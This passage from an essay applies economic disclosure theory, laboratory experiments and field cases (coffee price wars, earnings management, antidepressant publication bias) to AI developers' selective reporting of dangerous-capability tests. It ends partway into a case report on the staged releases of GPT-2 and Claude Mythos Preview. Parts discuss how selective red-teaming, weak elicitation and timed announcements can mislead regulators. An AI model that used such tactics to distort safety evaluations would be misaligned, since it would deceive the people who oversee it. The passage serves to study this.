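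Regulators can also require companies to disclose that a test took place while leaving disclosure of the results voluntary. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, show that a compulsory register of drug trials, combined with a voluntary database of results, can make both the trials and their results public. Once everyone knows that a trial took place, companies can no longer claim ignorance, and unravelling can work again. Dahm and colleagues add that this transparency discourages companies from running trials. A register of AI tests could have the same drawback. It would also do nothing about weak elicitation, because it would list only tests that someone had run.

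### When developers announce early, late or together

Even a company with good news may gain by waiting. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models a firm that can publish its private news before or after public news about the market arrives. Investors don't know whether the firm has any private news. Publishing can't be undone, so a firm that publishes first gives up the chance that good public news would have raised its share price further had it stayed quiet. Acharya explains that this can lead to a blackout before the public news, during which firms volunteer nothing.

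Bad public news also lowers investors' opinion of firms that have stayed silent. Firms will then publish their own news immediately if it is better than investors now assume, so announcements of bad news come in clusters. Good public news slows disclosure.

Suppose three developers want to look safe and have unpublished danger scores of 72, 75 and 78. The audience assumes that a silent developer's model scores 69, so all three keep quiet. Then another company's model causes an accident, and the audience raises its assumption to 80. All three now publish. A regulator might conclude that the danger has suddenly grown, although the developers have known their scores for months. But the regulator could see the same publications if the accident had prompted all three to test their models for the first time.

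Acharya and colleagues found that bad public news triggers these clusters only if firms could have published earlier. Smith's result about bell curves suggests why. If firms had to wait for the public news, bad news would lower expectations for firms that publish and firms that don't, and the share that publishes would stay the same. The clusters come from firms that had already decided not to publish.

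Public news may also be unreliable. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) studies reports that may be fake but are more likely to be accurate when the manager has private information. The model has no equilibrium in which managers follow a fixed rule for which news to disclose. Leaks about an AI developer could therefore make its silence harder to interpret.

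### When a late announcement is suspicious

All these disclosure models assume that the audience can verify news immediately, but outsiders may need months to check a claim that a new AI model is dangerous. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018) studies claims that take time to check, using political scandals as its main example. A sender wants the audience to believe something by a fixed deadline, such as an election. The sender gets the opportunity to make an announcement at a random time, and can then speak, wait or say nothing. An announcement starts a period of public scrutiny.

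Scrutiny helps a sender whose claim is true and hurts one whose claim is false. If people found early and late claims equally credible, a sender with a false claim would always speak late to avoid scrutiny. In equilibrium, early claims are more credible by just enough to offset the greater risk of exposure. Senders with true claims speak as soon as they can, while those with false claims tend to speak later or not at all.

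Suppose a legislature will vote on AI rules in a year, and a developer wants legislators to believe that its new model is dangerous. They initially think there is an even chance that it is. The developer knows the truth, and has to wait a year on average for an opportunity to publish evidence. If the model is harmless, outsiders need another six months on average to prove it after the announcement. The formulas of Gratton and colleagues then show how far legislators should believe a warning when they first hear it:

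| Time of the announcement | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| More than six and a half months before the vote | 100% |
| Six months before | 81% |
| Three months before | 43% |
| Just before | 34% |
| No announcement | 34% |

The earliest warnings are completely credible because a developer with a harmless model would run too great a risk of exposure by warning that early. A warning just before the vote is no more convincing than silence, though it may still be true, since some developers with dangerous models get their evidence only at the last minute.

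In this example, a developer with a harmless model has a 28% chance of raising a false alarm before the vote. If outsiders needed a year on average to expose a false alarm, instead of six months, that chance would rise to 43%. A staged release may slow scrutiny in this way because it keeps a model away from most outside testers. If restricted access became normal, even a developer that restricted its model for good reasons could make it easier for another to exaggerate the danger of its own.

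Gratton and colleagues tested the theory on 15 scandals from the first terms of five American presidents between 1977 and 2008. The scandals they classified as fake tended to come closer to the election than the real ones. With so few cases, the difference over the whole term could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.114), but it was clearer in the last 60 weeks (p = 0.003).

Gratton and colleagues also studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Companies whose shares later did worse than the market had tended to leave less time between announcing the sale and the first day of trading. This sample was much larger, with 529 companies followed for three years and 403 for five, but only the five-year results fitted the exact pattern the theory predicts. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether weak companies chose a short gap to avoid scrutiny or because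 they needed money sooner.

### When a late announcement is reassuring

*Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) reaches the opposite conclusion about late news. In its model, a manager may learn two pieces of information at different times, and investors can verify either one immediately. If the manager discloses only one, investors value the firm more highly when the disclosure comes late.

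Suppose an AI developer that wants to look safe publishes a reassuring hacking result but says nothing about biology. The audience has to guess whether the developer has a biology result and how bad it is. The audience can rule out a very reassuring one, because the developer would have published it.

If the hacking result came out late, the audience can rule out some further possibilities. The developer might have known its biology result before the hacking result, in which case it would have published a fairly good biology result then. Guttman and colleagues show that the results the audience can newly rule out are all worse than its average guess. Ruling them out improves the average, so the audience should think the model safer.

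The effect depends on good and bad results taking equally long to arrive. AI developers may well take longer over alarming results because they want to repeat the test before telling anyone. A late announcement would then be a bad sign about whatever the developer has left out. If the audience can check the news at once, a late announcement mainly provides information about what else the developer might know. If checking takes months, it also lets the developer avoid scrutiny before the deadline.

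### What an audience can correct for

| Practice | Hidden part | Correction available | Information that stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged precautions | What the restriction costs the developer, why the developer chose it and how much harm it prevents | Allow for how often developers would restrict a safe model anyway; scale up the observed harm if the safeguards' success rate is known | What would have happened without the precaution |
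| Selective red-teaming | Which tests the developer ran, how many times it ran them and how hard it tried | Assume the worst about missing results from known tests; subtract the average excess if n is known; calculate the chance of success over many attempts | Results of tests that outsiders don't know about; abilities that nobody tried to bring out |
| Timed announcements | When the developer learned the news and what else it knows | Give less weight to claims that leave little time for scrutiny before a decision | Whether the developer held back a late announcement or had only just learned the news |

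## Laboratory experiments on signal jamming

An audience can correct for a selected score by subtracting the average excess, or for a missing score by assuming the worst, but only if it thinks to do so. Economists have tested whether people do this by having them play these games for money in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the truth and can see the hidden action. The players are usually students, and none of the experiments below asked them to judge an AI model, so any conclusion about developers and regulators is an inference.

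### Whether people jam, and whether others correct for it

Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009) ran the cleanest test of Holmström's model in *Career concerns incentives*. They recruited 84 students in Bonn and London and put them in groups of three managers and four firms for 12 rounds. In each round the computer gave every manager an ability between 0 and 19, with each value equally likely, but didn't reveal it to the manager. The manager then chose an effort between 0 and 19, and each extra unit cost more than the last. The firms saw the results and made wage offers, and the manager could accept one. A firm earned the ability of each manager it hired minus the wage. Effort was worth nothing to the firm, so a manager's only strategic reason to make any was to look more able.

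In half the groups, firms saw only the sum of ability and effort. In the other half, they also saw ability, so effort couldn't fool them and a selfish manager should have made none. When firms couldn't see ability, any effort from 0 to 12 is consistent with the theory, depending on what firms would conclude from results they didn't expect. If they treat unexpectedly low results as a sign of the lowest ability and unexpectedly high ones as a sign of the highest, only an effort of 12 is consistent with it.

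Managers made an average effort of 6.96 when their ability was hidden and 4.17 when firms could see it (p = 0.01). The hidden-ability groups had the higher average in every round, so people do jam. Effort was pointless when firms could see ability, and Koch and colleagues attribute the 4.17 mostly to mistakes. Managers couldn't choose less than zero, so every mistake raised the average. They also had little reason to notice their mistakes, because those who made pointless effort still earned 8.31 on average in that round and lost money in only 11 of 129 cases. If managers in the hidden-ability groups made similar mistakes, the difference of about 2.8 between the groups measures jamming better than the full 6.96.

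After the eighth round, the experimenters asked the firms in the hidden-ability groups to estimate the average ability of managers with each possible result. The firms' average answers were close to the managers' true abilities. Managers also guessed the firms' answers fairly well. Only 46 of the 1,638 answers from both sides were impossible, such as an ability of 5 for a manager whose result was 2.

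To reach these answers, the firms subtracted more from high results than from low ones, rather than a fixed number from each. This made sense because managers' efforts varied widely. A result of 30 required an effort of at least 11, while a result of 6 required none. The wage offers were also cautious. An extra unit of effort raised the average offer by 0.43 and an extra unit of ability raised it by 0.38, a difference that could be due to chance. If every manager had made the same effort and firms had known it, both figures would have been 1.

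The firms' caution reduced the benefit of jamming, which also falls when a regulator is unsure what each developer wants. An extra unit of effort raised the two highest offers for each manager by about 0.47. The fifth unit cost 0.46 and the sixth cost 0.53, so a manager who understood the firms would have stopped at five. Koch and colleagues also get five when they calculate the best response to the firms' actual offers.

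### Why firms with accurate average beliefs lost money

Managers nearly always took the highest offer, which tended to come from the firm that had overestimated them most. Economists call this the winner's curse. In the hidden-ability groups, 76.64% of accepted offers lost money for the firm in the first six rounds, compared with 36.11% in the last six.

Koch and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning. After accounting for some firms being more prone to losses than others, they found that a firm that had just lost money was less likely to lose money in the next round. Luck may have contributed, because every group faced the same sequence of abilities, and a run of able managers in later rounds would have made hiring more profitable. But luck can't explain why firms that could see ability also soon stopped offering managers more than they were worth.

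The winner's curse matters for AI wherever the person or body that interprets the evidence most extremely makes the decision. If a developer can choose which country to launch in first, it will favour the one whose regulator found its safety tests most reassuring. Even if regulators were right on average, the model would still go to a country whose regulator had discounted the test results too little.

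### When visible effort was higher than hidden effort

An earlier experiment produced the opposite result. In *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market* (2003, journal version 2006), Irlenbusch and Sliwka tested 112 students in Erfurt with the same range of abilities and the same costs of effort. Managers worked harder when firms would later see their ability and could therefore work out their effort. Irlenbusch and Sliwka concluded that transparency strengthens career incentives.

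| | Ability hidden | Ability revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort, Irlenbusch and Sliwka (first period) | 3.54 | 5.60 |
| Average effort, Koch and colleagues | 6.96 | 4.17 |
| Wage gain per unit of effort, Irlenbusch and Sliwka | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Wage gain per unit of effort, Koch and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.02 |

Effort served a different purpose in each of the two experiments. In Erfurt, each round had two periods. Firms offered wages at the start of each period, managers chose their effort after accepting, and the employer kept everything the manager produced. A manager could therefore reward a generous wage by working hard. Many did so even in the second period, when they had nothing more to gain from it in that round, and those with higher wages worked harder. Firms seem to have looked for managers who would do this. Even when they already knew a manager's ability, they paid about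 0.32 more in the second period for each unit of effort in the first.

Koch and colleagues argue that Irlenbusch and Sliwka's experiment combined two motives for effort. Transparency removes the reason to fake ability, but makes it easier for people to show that they return favours. In Koch and colleagues' own experiment, managers chose effort only once, before any wage offers, and their effort benefited no firm, which removed the motive to show that they return favours. Firms that could see ability paid almost nothing for effort, and managers chose more effort when their ability was hidden than when it was revealed.

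Irlenbusch and Sliwka had considered a similar explanation and were only partly convinced. If managers were repaying favours more eagerly when firms could see their effort, effort should have risen more steeply with wages in that treatment, and it didn't. They thought it more likely that showing a willingness to work comes more naturally to people than trying to seem able. The account from Koch and colleagues also doesn't fully explain why effort with hidden ability was only about half as high in Erfurt as in their own experiment. Koch and colleagues suggest that the Erfurt players may have settled on one of the equilibria with low effort.

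Which experiment is the better guide to AI depends on whether the hidden action helps the audience. Searching hundreds of transcripts for the most frightening one doesn't help a regulator, just as effort didn't help the audience in the later experiment. Thorough elicitation is useful, like effort in the Erfurt experiment, and a developer may do more of it if the regulator can see and reward the work. Scrutiny might therefore lead the same developer to exaggerate less and test more.

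### Suspicion in the wrong places

Audiences can also be suspicious of the wrong evidence. In *Signal jamming models of fraudulent misreporting and economic prospects* (Kluger and Slezak, 2018), subjects playing managers reported a company's results, truthfully or not, and subjects playing shareholders bid for its shares. In theory, managers always exaggerate by the same amount, and shareholders can correct for this in every report except the highest possible one.

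The subjects behaved less consistently. Managers exaggerated only some of the time, and they exaggerated more often and by more when the true results were poor. Shareholders didn't always correct for the exaggeration, and when they did, they discounted low reports less than high ones. They also discounted relatively high reports more during an economic boom than during a slump, although managers exaggerated in the same way in both.

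Shareholders may therefore have been most lenient where managers had exaggerated most, since a manager who reports a terrible result as mediocre still submits a fairly low report. Similarly, an AI developer that wants to look safe could report an alarming test result as unremarkable, and a regulator who distrusts only glowing results would miss it.

Andrew Kloosterman's *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* (2022) found that participants were too cautious. The game resembles Fudenberg and Tirole's model, but it has no fixed end, and the entrant is unsure how strong demand is. When demand is high, the incumbent can secretly charge a price that makes the entrant lose money and perhaps leave.

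Kloosterman ran three versions of the experiment that differed in how much future profits counted relative to present ones. The more the future counted, the more often incumbents jammed and the less efficient the market became, as the theory predicts. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that expects to lead for years has more reason to discourage a follower than one that expects a rival to overtake it soon.

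Entrants also stayed out by mistake when the incumbent hadn't jammed, so not every entrant that stayed out was misled. Likewise, if a smaller AI developer drops a promising line of research, that alone doesn't show that a larger one misled it.

Entrants can learn more when they see what incumbents do. In *Oligopoly limit-pricing in the lab*, Müller, Spiegel and Yehezkel (2009) put subjects in groups of three, with two incumbents and a possible entrant. All three firms had the same costs, which were either high or low, but only the incumbents knew which. The entrant could profit from entering only if costs were low, and it saw each incumbent's price before deciding.

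If the entrant knew their costs, both incumbents would charge 40 when costs were low and 60 when they were high. Incumbents with low costs could pass for firms with high costs only if both raised their prices. Behaviour was mostly close to what it would have been with full information, and incumbents with high costs could keep the entrant out without distorting their prices. But in many cases incumbents with low costs charged more than 40.

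### When several senders compete

Regulators usually hear from more than one interested party. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, studied two senders who each tried to influence the same receiver. The senders had private preferences about what the receiver should do and sent their messages at the same time. The messages were cheap talk, so the senders couldn't alter any evidence. "Jamming" here means contradicting an opponent so that the receiver can't tell which sender is honest.

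The senders exaggerated from the start, but less than would have served them best, so their messages revealed more than the theory predicted. They exaggerated more as the experiment went on, and communication broke down. Minozzi and Woon call this unravelling, but it is the reverse of the unravelling that forces companies to disclose everything. Models in which people reason only a few steps ahead, or learn gradually from what others do, explained only part of the pattern. The senders seemed to know that they had to exaggerate, but adjusted too little to their own interests and to what their opponents had done before.

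The early messages were informative partly because the senders were not very good at the game. Companies that employ people to write their announcements may start out better at it than the students did. If claims about AI danger changed in the same way as the messages, they would become less informative the longer rival companies argued, and a regulator would learn most from what a company said before it had much reason to argue.

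The artificial setting may have encouraged some of the exaggeration. In an earlier experiment, *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (2012), Minozzi and Woon gave some subjects instructions in political language to test whether it changed their willingness to lie. Persistent exaggeration developed either way. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (2024), Minozzi and Woon raised the possibility that people who can send only a number exaggerate because the experiment gives them few other ways to communicate. AI developers, by contrast, can qualify and explain their claims.

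Consulting a second interested party may not help. In *The limited value of a second opinion* (2019), Minozzi and Woon varied the number of advisers, how biased they were and whether their biases pointed the same way. Decision-makers did no better with two opinions than with one, even when the advisers had opposing interests. This is discouraging for a regulator who hopes to find the truth by listening to a developer and one of its critics. An independent test might still help, because it would provide new evidence instead of another claim.

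Receivers corrected for exaggeration in an experiment on promises. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues found that people promised more when they had to compete to be trusted, but receivers did not expect more. In effect, a promise of 6 with competition meant what a promise of 5 meant without it.

The difference between these results fits the theory. When competition inflates everyone's promises by about the same amount, people can learn how much to discount them. Minozzi and Woon's receivers in the 2016 experiment faced senders with different, private motives, so no single adjustment would have worked. If AI developers all described their models a little more dramatically each year, regulators could probably adjust. That would be harder if some developers exaggerated the danger and others played it down.

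### Whether people suspect silence

Unravelling forces companies to disclose only if audiences are suspicious of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose it or stay silent. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted what receivers would do, and those who expected less suspicion withheld more.

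Feedback can replace the step-by-step reasoning in Smith's example of students and their grades. Suppose that danger scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that every developer has run the test and wants to look safe, and that a regulator assumes a silent developer's model scores 70. Developers with scores above 70 then stay silent, and their models average 85. If the regulator finds this out, it will assume 85 next time and 92.5 the time after, until almost everyone discloses. If the regulator never learns the true scores, it can keep assuming 70, and developers can keep hiding scores above 70.

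Senders also respond to whether their lies can be detected. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2019) studied experts who could make false announcements to investors over several rounds. Investors could later detect some lies, while others remained deniable. Concern for their reputation led experts to tell fewer detectable lies but did not reduce the deniable ones.

Many claims about AI danger are deniable in this sense. If a disaster that a developer warned of doesn't happen, the developer can credit its own precautions. If it reports finding no dangerous ability and other testers later find one, it can say they had better tools. Either explanation may be true. A developer that cares about its reputation might therefore report checkable facts accurately, such as the number of tests it ran, but slant its judgment of what they mean.

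### How a regulator's feedback differs from the laboratory's

The firms in the experiment by Koch and colleagues learned under favourable conditions. They knew the range of possible abilities, had a table of what each unit of effort cost and had passed a quiz on the rules. At the end of every round, the computer showed them the true ability of each manager they had hired. A regulator doesn't have a table like this for developers and may never learn how dangerous a model was.

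The firms needed few cases to improve, however. Each group had 36 managers to hire over the 12 rounds, or about nine for each firm. The typical firm had therefore hired only four or five managers before the second half, when its record improved so much. A regulator might see that many leading AI models in a year or two, but it wouldn't soon have a reliable answer about how dangerous each one was. Developers' methods and motives could also change in the meantime, whereas the rules in the laboratory stayed the same.

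Regulators have some advantages over the firms in the experiment. A regulator knows which company it is dealing with and can keep a record of its past claims, whereas the experimenters shuffled the order of the managers on the screen in every round so that firms couldn't recognise anyone. A regulator also has more time and can employ specialists.

The stakes were small, with subjects in the hidden-ability groups in Bonn earning an average of €11.45 for about 80 minutes. Larger sums would probably make both firms and managers try harder, but we can't tell from the experiments which would gain more. The results suggest that people learn faster from mistakes that cause them losses. Firms that offered more than a manager's visible ability lost an average of 16.39 units of the experiment's currency in that round and soon stopped, while managers who wasted effort still made a profit and were slower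 to change. A regulator who trusts a misleading test may lose nothing personally, particularly if the harm comes years later or falls on another country, and so may also be slow to learn.

Feedback also corrected high offers better than low ones. A firm that offered too much usually hired the manager and saw the loss, while one that offered too little usually hired nobody and never learned how able the manager was. Kloosterman's entrants had a similar problem, since a firm that stayed out of a market earned no profits there that could show demand was strong. A regulator that approves a dangerous model may discover the mistake through an accident, but one that blocks a harmless model will probably never learn that it was harmless.

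## Field evidence from coffee, accounting and drug trials

Outside the laboratory, observers can rarely see hidden actions directly. They learned about General Foods' campaign against a new coffee brand from files opened in a lawsuit, about how companies manage their earnings from executives who admitted to it in a survey, and about missing antidepressant trials from the American drug regulator's records.

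### Coffee: spoiling a rival's market test

The household goods maker Procter & Gamble bought the Folger coffee company in 1963. Folger was the best-selling coffee in the western United States, but Maxwell House, owned by General Foods, led in the East. Before launching Folger across the East, Procter & Gamble tested it in Cleveland from October 1971, in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh from early 1973, and in Syracuse from autumn 1974. The fullest account is the Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of General Foods Corporation* (1984), the record of a case in which the agency's lawyers accused General Foods of trying to monopolise coffee sales in such areas.

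General Foods fought back with coupons for shoppers and discounts for shops. In March 1972 its managers estimated that Folger would take 20% of eastern sales if they did nothing, and 10% if they fought it from its first day in each new city. They expected fighting to lose $4 million in the region in the first year but leave the coffee division $16.2 million better off over five years, and senior management chose to fight.

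Lewis Parker, the judge who first heard the case, compared the price of Maxwell House with its average variable cost, meaning the cost per pound of things that vary with sales, such as beans, labour and transport. He included advertising. In three of the test areas he found long periods in which General Foods sold below that cost:

| Area | Quarters below average variable cost | Largest yearly shortfall per pound |
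|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 4 of 12 | 1.4 cents (1.6% of the price) |
| Pittsburgh | 7 of 8 | 7.1 cents (9.5%) |
| Syracuse | 7 of 9 | 4.3 cents (5.2%) |

Nelson (2013), in *Antitrust as an Interdisciplinary Field*, cites evidence that in February and March 1974 General Foods received an average of $2.095, after discounts, for a three-pound can of Maxwell House in Pittsburgh, when the unroasted beans in it cost $2.10. The company kept its prices up elsewhere.

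General Foods also revived Horizon, a coffee it had tried and withdrawn in the 1960s, and sold it in parts of the Philadelphia and Syracuse districts. A former employee testified that the new can looked as much like Folger's as the company's lawyers would allow. Parker concluded that Horizon was a "fighting brand", one that a company sells only to disrupt a particular competitor. An internal document predicted that Horizon could make Folger take ten years instead of three to recover its costs. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Horizon had little effect in the Philadelphia district.

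Bolton and colleagues interpret the case as signal jamming. They illustrate the idea with a firm that would have to spend $30,000 to launch a product. It would earn $50,000 if demand were high, which has a 30% chance, and $10,000 if demand were low. Launching without a test would bring in $22,000 on average, less than the launch costs. The firm can instead test the market for $5,000 and launch only if demand is high. This gives it a 30% chance of a $20,000 profit, worth $6,000 on average, so it comes out $1,000 ahead after paying for the test. But if a price war made high demand look low a third of the time, the test would be worth only $4,000, and the firm would neither test nor launch.

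Procter & Gamble could see that Maxwell House was cheap, but not how well Folger's would have sold at normal prices. General Foods was therefore garbling the evidence rather than misleading its rival. Horizon could have garbled it further by attracting some of the people who wanted a milder coffee like Folger's.

### Why the coffee case fits jamming but does not prove it

Internal documents from both companies support this interpretation. Two senior General Foods managers testified that they had wanted to delay Folger's expansion, and one document estimated that a two-year delay would almost pay for their efforts. Nelson quotes another that proposed making Folger's managers "carefully consider the financial wisdom of further eastern expansion". The most direct evidence is a November 1975 memo in which Folger predicted that General Foods would respond more mildly in the rest of the Northeast.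 Folger would no longer be testing, so General Foods would have "no motivation to cloud our test results and discourage our expansion".

The memo also suggests that Procter & Gamble was correcting for the interference. By then it also had a more encouraging result from Syracuse, where General Foods at first gave shops smaller discounts than Folger did. Folger won 27% of sales there in less than a year, compared with 15% in its first year in Cleveland. Procter & Gamble attributed this partly to the weaker defence and partly to its change of tactics, from free samples to discounts for shops. It could therefore learn something about Folger's prospects by comparing cities, but it couldn't separate the two causes.

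General Foods may also have had simpler aims than spoiling a test. Making entry expensive discourages a rival even if the rival knows exactly how popular its product is. General Foods increased its marketing in Kansas City and Dallas, where Folger was already well established and had nothing to test, to use up money that Folger could have spent in the East. An advertising executive compared the Dallas campaign to bombing Hanoi. General Foods had also increased its promotions in every area that another coffee company, Hills Bros., entered when it moved into the East in the 1960s, so its reaction to Folger may simply have been how it treated newcomers. The financial analyses behind its defence all assumed that Folger would spread through the East anyway.

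Sources also disagree on how long General Foods delayed Folger. Bolton and colleagues say that Procter & Gamble took eight years from its first test to complete its expansion. By the Federal Trade Commission's dates, it took a little over six, from October 1971 to February 1978. Some of the delay had other causes. Because of a frost in Brazil in July 1972, Procter & Gamble decided not to launch in all the remaining eastern areas at once. After the Syracuse test, another freeze raised costs and made coffee prices unstable. Folger also avoided Baltimore and Washington until 1974 because it worried about how the Commission might respond.

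Parker dismissed the case in 1982, and the commissioners upheld his decision in April 1984. They found that the test areas were not separate markets. Transport added only about 1.2% to the retail price of coffee, and traders bought discounted coffee in one region to resell in another. When General Foods put a new lid on its cans in the Syracuse area, cans with that lid turned up in Los Angeles. Other brands had entered the same areas, and shoppers switched quickly when prices changed, so the commissioners saw no dangerous probability that General Foods would gain a monopoly. Parker had decided that the market was the whole country, but the commissioners said they didn't need to settle that.

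The commissioners also rejected Parker's figures for sales below cost, because he had charged all advertising and promotion to the quarter in which General Foods paid for it, although some of the benefit would last for years. They found that the evidence did not support the claim that General Foods had postponed Folger's expansion.

Their decision to dismiss came two years before Fudenberg and Tirole published their model, and it doesn't rule out jamming, because a company can spoil a rival's test without any hope of a monopoly. But the evidence about traders weakens the case for jamming. If some of the coffee that shops bought in a test city ended up elsewhere, sales there were an unreliable guide to local demand even without interference.

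Outsiders learned all this from hearings that produced more than 12,000 pages of testimony and ended almost ten years after the Cleveland test began. Even with access to both companies' files, they could not tell how well Folger would have sold in Cleveland or Pittsburgh without the price war. By 1980 Folger was the best-selling coffee in the country, so the lost information didn't keep it out permanently.

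### Accounting: when investors correct and managers distort anyway

In the 1980s, critics accused American companies of sacrificing their long-term interests for the next quarter's earnings. The accusation puzzled economists, because investors who understood the harm should have paid less for the shares. In 1989 Jeremy Stein published a model in which investors understand the harm and managers inflate earnings anyway. Hermalin and Weisbach give a simplified version with two periods.

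Managers can secretly add an amount a to this period's earnings, for example by borrowing on bad terms. Reported earnings are the company's underlying quality, plus a, plus noise. Inflating earnings reduces what the company is eventually worth, and each extra dollar of inflation does more damage than the last. Investors subtract the inflation they expect from the reported figure, as Holmström's employers do with effort. They also deduct the damage they expect the inflation to cause when they value the company.

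Each shareholder has a probability q of having to sell as soon as the earnings come out. One more dollar of inflation raises the price a seller gets by λ, the weight on the evidence. The seller escapes the extra damage because the buyer can't see it, while shareholders who keep their shares bear it. Managers who act for the current shareholders therefore inflate earnings until

qλ = (1 − q) × marginal damage

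As an invented example, let q and λ both be 0.5, and suppose that inflating earnings by $a million does $a²/20 million of damage. The marginal damage is a/10, so the managers inflate earnings by $5 million and the company eventually loses $1.25 million. Investors expect this and value the shares correctly on average. But if the managers reported honestly, investors would still deduct for both inflation and damage, and would undervalue the company by $3.75 million, with $2.5 million coming from underestimating its quality and $1.25 million from damage that the managers hadn't done.

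More selling makes the problem much worse. If q were 0.8, the managers would inflate earnings by $20 million and do $20 million of damage. If shareholders could decide whether to sell, and investors couldn't observe the decision, all the shareholders would plan to sell and would want earnings inflated as much as possible. Hermalin and Weisbach suggest this is one reason securities rules make controlling shareholders commit in advance to a pattern of buying or selling. In Stein's original model, which has no last period, the inflation continues at the same level forever.

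John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). They asked what each executive's company might do, within the accounting rules, if it might miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said it might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said it might delay a new project, even if this meant a small sacrifice in value. When asked how much long-term value the company would give up to avoid bumpy earnings, 78% said at least some, though most of them chose "small".

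Hermalin and Weisbach cite the survey as consistent with Stein's model. It is good evidence that managers will give up real value to change how earnings look, but much weaker evidence about whether investors correct for this. Some interviews suggest that they try. Executives said that investors expect any healthy company to find an extra cent of earnings per share, so a company that narrowly misses its target looks as if it has serious hidden problems. An honest manager in Stein's model faces the same penalty.

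Companies that smooth their earnings this way give up useful research and projects. Investors probably lose some information too, because companies differ in what they would sacrifice for smoother earnings and investors can't easily tell them apart. In the survey, 22% of the executives said their companies would sacrifice nothing. The survey shows how common the practice is, but not which companies engage in it.

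### Drug trials: a regulator that saw every result

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give its trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors have mostly relied on medical journals, where companies and researchers can choose what to submit and editors can choose what to print.

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues looked up 74 antidepressant trials in the agency's files and then searched the journals for the same trials. Their paper, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), covers 12 drugs and 12,564 patients.

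| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared successful, but in the FDA's files only 38 of 74 (51%) were. The journals also made the drugs look more effective. Their average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the published articles, 32% larger than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. When Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's results for each drug, all 12 still did better than a placebo, so the journals exaggerated the benefit of drugs that did work.

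A sceptical reader could have guessed that journals favour positive results, but would have struggled to correct for it because the inflation in published effects ranged from 11% for one drug to 69% for another. If the reader had known the average inflation and reduced every published effect accordingly, the estimate for the least inflated drug would have been about 16% too low and the estimate for the most inflated one 28% too high. To do better, the reader needed to know which trials were missing for each drug.

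The FDA had the full list of trials and knew how each company had originally planned to measure success. The plans mattered for the 11 trials that appeared in journals as if they were positive. A reader who counted missing trials would not have noticed anything wrong with these, but the FDA could compare their results with the plans.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them, since both leave the same gap in the literature. Either way, what the FDA knew did little for doctors while it stayed in the agency's files. The FDA had approved the first of these drugs in 1987, about 20 years before the comparison appeared.

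In 2005 leading medical journals started to require researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients, and a 2007 American law required the sponsors of many trials to post their results. Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Fifteen of the trials were not positive, and journals reported 7 of those accurately, a far larger share than before. The inflation of the average effect fell from 0.10 standard deviations to about 0.05. Registration may not explain all of the improvement, because the new comparison covered only four drugs and medical publishing changed in other ways over the same years.

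Registration also works only if people comply. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that should have posted results under the American law. Only 41% had posted them on time, and 64% had posted them at all. The law allowed fines, but the government had not imposed any. Still, outsiders could use the register to see which results were missing and who should have posted them, which readers of the older antidepressant trials could not do.

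### Why AI developers are harder to check

Turner and colleagues could count 22 unpublished failures because the FDA had a list of 74 trials. Outsiders have no comparable list of the tests that AI developers run for dangerous abilities. They can compare a published score with their own test of the same model, but they can't tell what share of the developer's results that score represents. A register of AI tests would help only if it recorded how the developer planned to run and score each test, because a list of trials alone would not have exposed the 11 that journals presented as successes.

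AI also changes faster than these products did. An antidepressant is the same chemical 20 years later, so patients could still benefit from a correction in 2008. Maxwell House was still competing with Folger when the commissioners ruled, more than 12 years after the Cleveland test. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and may change its tools and safeguards even sooner. An investigation as slow as the coffee case would end long after the decision on whether to release the model, though it could still reveal how the developer had behaved.

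The hardest difference to overcome is that there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Companies report earnings in dollars, and antidepressant trials use established scales for the severity of depression, so Turner and colleagues could measure the inflation. Two tests of a model's hacking ability may use different tasks, tools and time limits, so a gap between their scores needn't mean that anyone distorted either one. Changing the measure of success after the results are in is a warning sign in a drug trial, but an AI developer may have a good reason to replace a test, for instance that new models solve every task in it.

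## Case reports: the staged releases of GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, each telling the public that its language model was too dangerous to release. Outsiders had to judge both warnings from announcements, partial tests and what happened afterwards.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, saying it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. The Economist's *Mythical monster* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had accused OpenAI of hyping a routine advance and keeping others from checking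 its results. Its defenders saw the delay as a sensible rehearsal for more dangerous models.

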